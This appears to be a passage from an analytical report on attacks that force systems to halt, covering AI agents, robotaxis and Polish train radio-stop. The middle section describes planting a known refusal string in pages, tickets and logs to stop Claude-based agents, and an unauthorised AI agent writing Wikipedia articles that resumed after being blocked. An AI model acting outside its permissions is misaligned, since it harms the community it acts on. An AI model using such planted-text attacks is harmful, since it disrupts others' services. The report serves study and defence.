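The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for the models that responded most. The six commercial models lost about 0.10 on average, while the six open models, most of which rarely quit, gained about 0.04. The loss was also small because most models had low helpfulness scores to begin with. A score of 1 means the agent had only a small chance of completing the task, so quitting usually gave up a task that was going badly anyway.

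All 144 scenarios were ambiguous by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would cause false alarms, where an agent quits an ordinary task.

The simulator created difficult situations to elicit unsafe actions from agents, and no one in the experiment tried to make them quit. An attacker who knew an agent had these instructions could create ambiguity on purpose, for example by adding a second address to a shared note. The 72% quit rate for Claude 4 Sonnet suggests this could work, though real tools and an attacker's own additions might change the rate.

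Quitting may still be right in this case. If the second address belongs to the attacker, a wrong guess could lose all the money, while a halt delays the task until the owner can be asked. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse response and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and stopping. A clarifying question would shorten a forced halt if someone is there to answer it.

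### A test string that stopped agents

In 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a string of characters that made its models refuse to continue, so that developers could test how their programs handled a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warned that refusals would continue until the program removed or changed the part of the conversation that had caused them.

Anyone could copy the string, and it worked if an agent merely read it, even without obeying it as an instruction. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could put it, including support tickets, wiki pages, program logs and shared chats. If a program saved the conversation and sent it again with each new request, one planted copy could block every later request.

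People did use the string to stop agents. *Blocking Claude*, by the blogger Aphyr, describes adding it to every page of a blog in response to AI-generated spam. In Aphyr's tests, Claude ignored the string unless it was formatted as computer code. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work.

The best-documented case happened on Wikipedia in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteer editors found that an AI agent built on Claude was writing articles without permission. One editor posted the string where the agent would read it, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor then blocked its account. The following week, the agent became active again on its own discussion page. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. Public records of the agent's code suggested that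 its operator had changed the software between the two attempts.

Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) says that the string didn't work, which may refer to the second attempt. clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), published under the agent's own name, supports the version in which the first attempt succeeded. It describes how the session ended every time a scheduled program fetched the page. An AI wrote this account, so its details deserve some caution, but they fit Anthropic's description of how refusals persisted.

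According to the account, it took 12 hours to find the cause. The sessions ended without an error message, as they might have after a timeout or a programming mistake. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the operator first removed the agent's Wikipedia task. The failures continued, probably because the string was already in the saved conversation. The operator fixed the problem by clearing that history and having the software replace the string before the model read it.

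A single edit to a public page was therefore enough for an attack that took half a day to repair. The repair was slow mainly because the cause was hard to diagnose, since a filter for one known string is easy to write. Anthropic's current documentation warns developers that refusals are marked as successful responses, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss them.

Frichette reports that by May 2026 the string no longer caused refusals, and the current documentation doesn't include it. The documentation now recommends sending a refused request to another Claude model. This should help when only one model refuses, but less when the request contains text that many models refuse, such as the planted documents about invented risks.

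The string worked because the system recognised it exactly, so these cases are not evidence of whether unfamiliar text would stop an agent. They do show that the effect of a halt depends on what happens next. Frichette points out that a customer could plant the string in their own content to stop an AI program that checks that content for rule violations. The halt lets the content through if the company publishes whatever the program hasn't rejected, but it blocks only that customer's content if the company holds each item until its check is complete.

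## Robotaxis that stopped in the street: protests, a blackout and what followed

San Francisco has had two well-documented waves of driverless taxis stopping in traffic. In July 2023, protesters stopped cars one at a time by putting traffic cones on them. In December 2025, a power cut led to about 1,600 stoppages in one day, with no attacker involved.

### Traffic cones on the hood

In the summer of 2023, two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The fleet figures in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* add up to about 400 cars on the road at night, three quarters of them from Cruise.

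An anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel wanted to stop Waymo and Cruise from expanding, so it announced a "Week of Cone" before a vote by the state regulator. In a video, the group told viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the hood (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

A car with a cone on its hood flashed its orange lights and did not move until someone removed the cone or rebooted the system, according to Electrek (2023). The companies sent teams to free the cars. Activists told Mission Local that a team could arrive in as little as ten minutes, but nobody seems to have published an average response time.

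Mission Local's reporter followed four activists on the night of 8 July. They set out at about 9:30 p.m. and had stopped three cars by 11. On its most successful night that week, the group stopped about ten vehicles, and it sometimes stopped the same Cruise car more than once. By August, KQED put the total at dozens.

The group used abandoned cones, which were free, but four people spent 90 minutes stopping three cars, or two hours of one person's time per car. If a team freed each car after ten minutes, the activists spent twelve times as much time as the cars lost. Even ten halts of half an hour each would have lost the companies only five hours of driving, which 400 cars do in 45 seconds. These figures support Cruise's statement to Taylor that the protest had little impact on its fleet.

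The activists also deliberately limited the harm. They avoided stopping cars at bus stops, in the middle of intersections or with passengers inside, though dark windows hid at least one passenger, a woman who shouted at them from inside a Waymo. People without such rules could do far more harm with each cone.

Waymo replied that the activists misunderstood how its cars work, called the protest vandalism and said it would notify the police. Neither company answered questions about why a cone disables a car, so the cause remains uncertain. Mission Local's account suggests that the cars follow a cautious rule about cones. Kerr, who covered the protests for the US broadcaster NPR, instead reported that the cone confuses the car's sensors. A cone on the hood is much closer to the sensors than any cone on the road, so the software may not have recognised it as a cone. If so, the protests would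 be a rare example of an unfamiliar input stopping a deployed system.

The protests seem to have faded for reasons other than a technical fix. In August 2023, the regulator voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours, and the group lost the vote it had tried to influence. Members were still putting cones on cars late that month. In October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, which left only Waymo's cars to target. Waymo may have changed how its cars respond to a cone on the hood, but it hasn't announced this. Cones placed around its cars still trapped them in Denver in 2026.

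### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explained that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

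The company later filed a timeline with the state regulator (Waymo, 2026). The next table also includes a text message from the mayor, quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | First signals go dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
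| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor tells Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

The requests surged well after the power failed. PG&E put the peak of the outage at about 3 p.m., according to Smart Cities Dive, two hours before Waymo's staff fell behind. The sun set just before 5 p.m. that day, so darkness or evening traffic may have increased the cars' uncertainty, but Waymo hasn't explained the delay.

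Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. That is an average of nearly two per car, though some cars may have stopped several times and others never. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars when it wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled".

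More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand. If every stoppage had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. The true total must be higher, but Waymo has not disclosed how long its cars obstructed traffic.

As Waymo points out, the count also includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic or another driver's erratic behaviour. It leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes.

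SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

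### Why the staff fell behind

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (February 2026) that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars. The figure for December is not public, but 70 is a reasonable guess.

If each confirmation takes a minute, 70 people can answer 70 requests a minute. The 7,000 crossings over the 11 hours from noon averaged fewer than 11 a minute. At that rate, the staff could have confirmed every crossing with about 60 people free. They fell behind, which suggests that the requests came in bursts, that each took much longer than a minute, or that only some of the staff were handling them. Waymo's description of a "concentrated spike" supports the first explanation.

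Even a moderate burst of requests can cause long waits. If 141 cars, about a sixth of those in the area that day, request help at the same moment, the first 70 get an answer immediately, the next 70 wait a minute, and the last waits two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage.

Companies can employ so few people because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose that each of the 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about 8 would need help at once, and more than 20 would need it less than 0.1% of the time, so a team of 20 would almost always be enough. During a blackout, the cars' needs are no longer independent, because the blackout affects hundreds of them at once.

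Dark signals were familiar to the cars, which had a rule for them and usually crossed. The number of dark signals was new, but no single car could detect that. The blackout is therefore strong evidence about what happens when many cars share a few human helpers, but weak evidence about how cars respond to unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar object would presumably cause the same backlog if it made as many cars request help at once.

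Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Koopman said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. By Waymo's timeline, the company took about 55 minutes to do so.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross intersections more decisively. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city officials that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

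This is a sensible response to a queue, because one human decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. It works when the cases have a common cause that the operator can identify. It also removes a human check at the intersections where Waymo once thought the check worthwhile. By Chow's rule, removing it is right if waiting now does more harm than the errors the check prevents would, but Waymo has published no figures on those errors.

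### What an attacker would have to reproduce

An attacker who wanted the same result would need a trigger that makes cars request help and that many cars would encounter within a few minutes. The company would also have to be unable to answer all the requests together quickly. Cutting power to a third of a city would have met these conditions in December, but anyone able to do that could cause much worse harm than stopped taxis.

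Disabling a single signal would achieve much less. Even if all 1,593 stoppages happened at dark signals, cars crossed such signals successfully more than four times for each stoppage. Most of the stoppages probably happened after the queue for staff had formed. With staff free to answer, a car at one dark signal would usually move on quickly.

Cones are also a poor way to stop many cars at once. The four activists whom Mission Local followed stopped one car every half hour. If each halt lasts ten minutes, a team like theirs keeps an average of a third of a car out of service, so stopping 100 cars at once would take 300 teams, or 1,200 people. Fewer people might be enough if they stopped cars faster than the companies' roadside crews could remove the cones, because each halt would then last longer. The companies don't say how many crews they have.

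An attack may need to last only until the company suspends service, though. On 20 December, the backlog had lasted about an hour when Waymo suspended service, and riders had to wait until the next day. Suspending service was right, since more cars would have caused more obstruction.

### Mass orders, harassment and a blocked side street

In July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz organized a prank in which 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk. The prank required only ordinary ride requests. None of the participants got in, and each paid a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that the resulting jam led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning. Gadget Review's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* reports that the closed area extended two blocks in each direction.

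The attack therefore cost $250 in fees. It was an ordinary denial of service, a flood of valid requests, and didn't depend on the cars encountering anything unfamiliar. But it shows that 50 people with phones can bring 50 cars to one place at a chosen time, which would be much harder for people carrying cones. The company could defend against this fairly easily, for example by limiting how many cars it sends to one street or raising the fee for repeated no-shows.

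Other people have stopped cars to harass the passengers. Gazetteer SF describes a series of such incidents involving Waymos in San Francisco. In one, a man outside the car pulled a knife, then walked away. In another, graffiti writers surrounded a car and drew on it while a man and his dog sat inside.

Standing in front of a robotaxi reliably stops it, because no one wants it to drive into a pedestrian. A human driver might reverse or edge away, and a robotaxi could perhaps learn to do the same where there is room. Waymo tells riders in a stopped car to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them get out if they think that is best. In May 2026, at the regulator's request, Waymo supplied more information on how it protects riders during disruptions, according to a letter by Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the agency.

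During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people vandalised and burned several Waymo cars. Waymo removed its cars from downtown but kept serving the rest of the area (Fortune, 2025). Downtown riders lost the service because of physical attacks on the cars, not because anyone exploited a rule about stopping.

Some residents just want the cars to stay away. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a resident of a dead-end street in San Francisco who tried to block them with an orange cone after complaints to the company and the city had no effect. A sign asked human drivers to move the cone, drive in and put it back. A person can get out and move a cone, while a robotaxi can only wait or turn round, and a better detector can't remove that difference.

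None of these cases comes close to the scale of the blackout.

### Remote help under scrutiny

The blackout led politicians to ask how much driverless cars depend on people. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. All seven refused to say how often staff help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

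The senator's report focuses more on latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and a staff member. The companies that answered gave averages of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each way. Waymo reported 0.15 seconds for staff in the US and 0.25 for those abroad, who make up half its remote workforce. These delays could matter to a moving car, but they contributed almost nothing to the stoppages in December, when cars were waiting for a staff member to become free. The shortest stoppage in the count lasted two minutes, 480 times as long as Waymo's overseas latency.

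Several companies told Markey's office that cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, usually at the roadside, when they can't reach remote staff in time. During the blackout, some of Waymo's cars instead waited at intersections. A rule for lost connections may not apply when the connection works but no remote staff are free to answer.

Remote staff can also give wrong answers. The companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from remote staff and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Pressure to clear a queue could make such mistakes more likely, though nobody has linked this one to a backlog.

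California has since set time limits for companies to respond in an emergency. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also give a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area. Such an order could have cleared the scene of a fire much faster than a phone call left on hold for 53 minutes, if the cars could still move.

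Robotaxis continued to block streets in 2026. KTVU described a video of a Waymo blocking a street that emergency crews were trying to use at the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations "they have no script to handle". This description is closer to a problem with unfamiliar inputs than the blackout was, but it doesn't show how many cars stopped as a result.

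### Cars that kept going when they should have stopped

The most serious action against Waymo in 2026 came after its cars failed to stop when they should have. In May, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas. The next day it paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones, according to SFist (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a separate recall over cars that drove past signs closing freeway ramps.

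The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. It recorded three more on 9 November, when three cars drove into an active construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes, usually to clear the road ahead. Most drivers who have never seen it would slow down and stay behind, as Hogan did the first time.

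California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Before the cars may return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company noted that none of the incidents had caused a collision or injury, and took its cars off freeways in other states too.

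Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had no software fix yet, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but might not stay stopped. Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reports that the problem affected software older than an update of 17 September.

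When traffic lights fail, police often direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco in December. A car that crosses dark intersections more readily but doesn't reliably stay stopped for an officer could be dangerous in the next power cut. There is no evidence that Waymo's changes after the blackout caused the fault with hand signals or the freeway incidents, but both show why the company can't solve the problem of needless halts simply by making its cars less likely to stop.

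Stopping more readily in construction zones would protect workers, but it might also make the cars easier to trap with stray cones. Better recognition could reduce both problems. Until then, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways, which protects workers there but leaves every rider without a freeway route.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can show that a kind of halt is possible and sometimes how much harm it did. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people film a car with a cone on its hood or one blocking a fire engine, but hardly anyone films a car that waits 40 seconds for remote staff and then drives on.

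Reports also rarely separate deliberate halts from accidental ones. San Francisco's fire chief told the Washington Post in 2023 that crews had logged 66 incidents with driverless cars since May 2022, including cars that blocked fire engines. The incidents began long before the cone protests. A few deliberate stops would be hard to distinguish from them unless the people responsible posted a video.

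The companies have better records but keep most of them private. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that, at a public meeting on 9 January 2026, Waymo cited trade secrets in refusing to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout. The company released the count three weeks later, but still treats the stoppage data in its quarterly reports as confidential. In March, its representatives declined to tell the city the ratio of remote staff to cars, although Waymo had published the number of each two weeks earlier.

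The most important missing figure is how often cars request help on a normal day. Suppose again that 70 people each answer one request a minute, and that all 3,000 cars are on the road. If each car sends a request once an hour, the staff receive 50 a minute, and an attacker who adds more than 20 a minute creates a growing backlog. If each car sends one every five hours, the attacker has to add more than 60 a minute.

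If each of the 4,488 cars in the November recalls made one request an hour, Waymo would receive about 75 requests a minute, which is more than 70 people could answer even without an attack. Waymo was still running its service, so by then it must have had more staff, faster answers or cars that asked less often. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't calculate how many forced halts would overload the service today.

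## When stopping is the right default: standards, law and the incentives of other people

Hiring more remote staff would shorten waits like those in the blackout, but a halted car would still need somewhere safe to wait. Some machines are safe wherever they stop, while others have to keep going until they reach a safe place.

When something goes wrong, a fail-safe design puts the machine in a state where it can do little harm, usually by stopping it. In a lift, electric power holds the brake open. If the power fails, a spring closes the brake and the lift stops. The passengers may have to wait an hour for an engineer, but they are in little danger.

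An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a fail-operational design, which keeps enough of the machine working after a failure to reach safety. A twin-engine airliner, for example, can fly to an airport on one engine. Such a design costs more because engineers have to duplicate every part the aircraft can't do without.

A car in a live traffic lane falls between the two. It can stop within seconds, but a driver behind may hit it, and an ambulance may be unable to pass. In a car park, stopping is usually enough. On a freeway, the car should keep enough steering, braking and sensing to reach the shoulder.

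An attacker who triggers the fallback of a fail-safe machine ends its service at once. A fail-operational machine carries on with reduced service, but it may then be easier to attack again, since backup systems are often simpler than the ones they replace.

### What counts as a safe stop for a car

The term "minimal risk condition", for a car's stable stopped state, comes from J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A vehicle should reach this condition "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". A level 3 system can rely on a person in the car to take over, but a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so a taxi with an empty driver's seat needs to be level 4 or higher.

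J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure and the surroundings, and sets no minimum. In a post for Stanford CIS (2022), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. If any stop a system can manage counts, a system that can only stop in its own lane always reaches the condition, and is therefore level 4. But the typical level 3 system also stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond, so it would count as level 4 too, and level 3 would no longer exist.

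Smith proposes that, at minimum, the car should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or a fault outside the driving system makes this impossible. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is acceptable. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do, but Smith would still count it as a failure because a working system would have pulled over.

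Autoware clearly fell below this floor when two boxes beside an empty lane made it stop permanently, because the road was open and only the planner's safety margin kept the car from moving. A Waymo surrounded by cones in Denver is a harder case. It can't reach the kerb without hitting a cone, so the surroundings may excuse the stop, though a human driver would get out and move one.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith applied the argument to the blackout. Smith says that if a car waits for remote help in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't stop, it arguably belongs at level 3. But a level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each request for help separately.

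Other standards allow stops that Smith's floor would often rule out. ISO 23793-1 covers the manoeuvres that bring a car to a minimal risk condition. According to *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, a catalogue entry from Senegal's standards body, ASN, it sets requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, both of which leave the car in traffic. The standard also covers how a system should choose a manoeuvre for the situation, so it doesn't present these two as adequate everywhere.

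### The rules in late 2026

California adopted rules for driverless cars in April 2026 that come close to Smith's floor. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to describe how a car will stop safely after a dangerous failure of its driving system, which includes moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". A company could argue that moving was impracticable because its software found no clear path. Smith's proposal would not allow that excuse.

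The rules on emergencies took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Besides the 30-second limit for answering emergency calls, they require a voice link in or on the car so that an official nearby can reach staff within 30 seconds. Staff must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. These duties shorten a halt whatever its cause, but only when an emergency official gets involved, so a bus driver stuck behind the car can't use them.

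California's reporting rules miss most stops that end without anyone having to retrieve the car. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while it waits for advice, then drives away, would not count. Of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages in the blackout, perhaps only the 63 or so that ended with someone retrieving the car by hand would qualify.

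Companies that test driverless cars must report each time a car is immobilised, including how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also report whether several of their cars got stuck within 50 metres of one another. But they don't have to report what caused the stop, so a prank with a cone could look the same as a software fault in the reports.

Experts Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings (a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator) say companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. This would address the main risk in the blackout, since the number of cars that can request help at once grows with the fleet. Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

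On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN vehicle regulations take at least six months to enter into force. The drafters used the term "mitigated risk condition" and discussed guidance on what counts as unreasonable disruption to traffic (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

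SAE pointed out that under the April draft, manufacturers would have to report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place, which the draft didn't define (SAE's note is summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). If the final text keeps this gap, a car that blocks a junction could count as a success.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires that the people overseeing a system classed as high-risk can, where appropriate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient against errors and against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to alter their outputs or performance. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

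Article 15 arguably covers forced halts, because making a system abstain alters its performance. But its examples of attacks include inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", and an abstention isn't quite a mistake. The Act's high-risk list includes emergency patient triage systems, but cars come under separate EU vehicle law, so the two articles don't apply to them directly. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

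### An emergency stop that anyone could trigger

A fail-safe stop also needs protection against people who trigger it without good reason. Polish trains have a system called radio-stop, which makes them brake when they receive a certain series of tones on an open analogue radio channel. Nothing in the signal proves who sent it. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired report that the frequencies and tones were known and the equipment was cheap.

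On the night of 25 August 2023, someone used the signal to stop more than 20 trains near Szczecin, and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to the Ukrainian transport portal CFTS. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that more false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four provinces on 29 August.

The railway operator, PKP PLK, kept the system running. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, said in a statement reported by Radio Kraków that radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events. He also said that false signals were fairly common and delayed passenger trains by between tens of seconds and just under 20 minutes. The disruption near Szczecin seems to have lasted longer. But even if each of the 25 trains on 29 August lost 20 minutes, the delays would total just over eight hours, a small loss compared with a collision that the system could prevent.

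The operator focused on shortening each halt. Merchel later told Radio Kraków that after an alarm, the dispatcher and driver immediately check whether it came from their area, and if it didn't, the train moves on within minutes. Trains still stop automatically, but staff quickly decide when they can resume. However, staff who have dealt with many false alarms may dismiss a real one.

Replacing the radios is slow and expensive. Merchel put the cost at about 200 million złoty, most of it to be paid by the train companies. In January 2025, the Polish Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) said that the analogue system could be switched off completely only once a digital one, GSM-R, was running. The project was meant to cover about 13,800 kilometres of line, and the ministry could not give a completion date. In February 2026, PKP PLK's *GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* reported that GSM-R covered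 about 1,500 kilometres.

Authentication can also block legitimate alarms. If some trains accept only coded signals while some workers still carry old radios, a worker who sees a blocked track may be unable to stop an approaching train. An open signal works for anyone with a railway radio. Poland's operator therefore had good reason to tolerate false alarms until compatible equipment was in place.

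Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer, within days of the first stops. Another man stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year before several agencies jointly caught him in the act. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from Poland's internal security agency (ABW), says that his actions risked a major disaster. Merchel had said that false stops never affected safety.

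California's emergency messages, which order a company to clear its cars from an area, could have a similar weakness. A company can lose its permit if its cars enter the area anyway, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The message can be sent through any commonly available means of communication, so a convincing fake could keep robotaxis out of a whole district.

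The company has some protection. Officials must notify the company before they begin to use the service, so that it can set up a way to recognise them. Manufacturers must also certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting "false vehicle control commands". This kind of check works for messages, but a car that stops for a traffic cone has no way to verify who put it there.

### Why always yielding invites people to take advantage

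An attacker usually has to make some effort to stop a machine, but anyone who wants to cross the road has a reason to stop a car. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats an encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of chicken, in which each side does better if the other gives way. The next table uses invented numbers, with the pedestrian's result first. A short wait is a loss of 1, and a collision is a loss of 100.

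| | Car drives on | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Crossing is better than waiting only if the pedestrian expects the car to yield. A human driver may be drunk, distracted or aggressive, so the pedestrian can't be sure the car will stop. With these numbers, crossing is worse than waiting on average if the chance that the driver fails to stop is above 1%.

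A driverless car that always yields removes that doubt. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gives way to a human driver but crosses in front of a driverless car, according to UC Santa Cruz. Pedestrians could then cross whenever they liked, which would make city streets more pleasant to walk in but slow the cars down. Millard-Ball suggests the slower travel could make people less willing to adopt driverless cars.

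*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox and colleagues, 2018) models the same encounter as a series of steps, with each side choosing at every step whether to slow down. When position was the only way to signal intent, the best strategy for both sides included some chance of a collision. A company can't reasonably program its cars to hit people occasionally. Fox and colleagues suggest looking for other signals and controls to make a collision less likely.

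One such control is a penalty for obstruction. In the table's terms, a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing instead of waiting. If the chance of a fine is 1 in 50, the fine has to exceed 50 to outweigh that gain on average. Someone who wants to punish the company or harass a passenger may gain much more, so the expected fine would have to be larger too. The law also has to make obstruction an offence in itself, because trapping a car with cones, as in Denver, may cause no damage.

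Penalties require the authorities to identify the offender. Robotaxis carry cameras, so a person who stands in front of one is easier to identify than someone with a radio beside a Polish railway. But a person who leaves two boxes beside the road at night may be gone before the first car arrives. Fines could also discourage people from crossing where they are entitled to, unless the law clearly distinguishes crossing a street from deliberately blocking it.

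People may also take advantage less often than the model predicts. The model assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless, and The Drive notes that they may hesitate while human and automated drivers share the road. This matters less for today's robotaxis, whose rooftop sensors make them easy to recognise.

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and studied how 67 people reacted to the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Pedestrians generally handled the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk as they were about to step out. The study was small and the car was a novelty, so the results don't show how people would behave after years of living with cars that always stop.

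San Francisco has had such cars for years, and incidents there suggest that a few people exploit them. But Waymo has kept expanding, which would be hard if most pedestrians behaved as the model predicts. Pedestrians may hold back partly out of politeness and partly because stepping in front of a car still feels dangerous, even if the car nearly always stops.

The model also covers only people who want to cross and therefore delay the car by just a few seconds. Someone who wants the car to stay put gains from the halt itself, and will keep blocking it as long as that gain outweighs the risk of a penalty. So evidence that most pedestrians are considerate doesn't show that the car is safe from a few determined attackers.

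### Five questions for a designer

A designer deciding whether a system should stop can ask five questions. Here are rough answers for a driverless car, a hospital system that sorts patients by urgency, and a coding agent.

| Question | Driverless car | Medical triage system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe state to stop in? | Yes at the kerb, often not in a traffic lane | Only if a clinician takes over promptly | Usually, unless it is halfway through a change |
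| What does delay cost? | Little for most trips, much more if an ambulance is stuck behind | Sometimes a life | Usually some working time |
| Can a wrong action be undone? | Not a serious collision | Not if a patient dies untreated | Most edits can, but leaked passwords can't |
| How cheaply can an outsider cause a halt? | With a free traffic cone | With an online form, if the public can use one | With a hostile web page |
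| Who else is stopped? | Traffic and other cars waiting for staff | Patients who need the same clinician | Often nobody, unless others share the reviewer |

Chow's rule compares the harm from delay with the harm from wrong actions. The other questions matter because an attacker can choose where and how often the system stops, and can use those stops to harm people who never used it.

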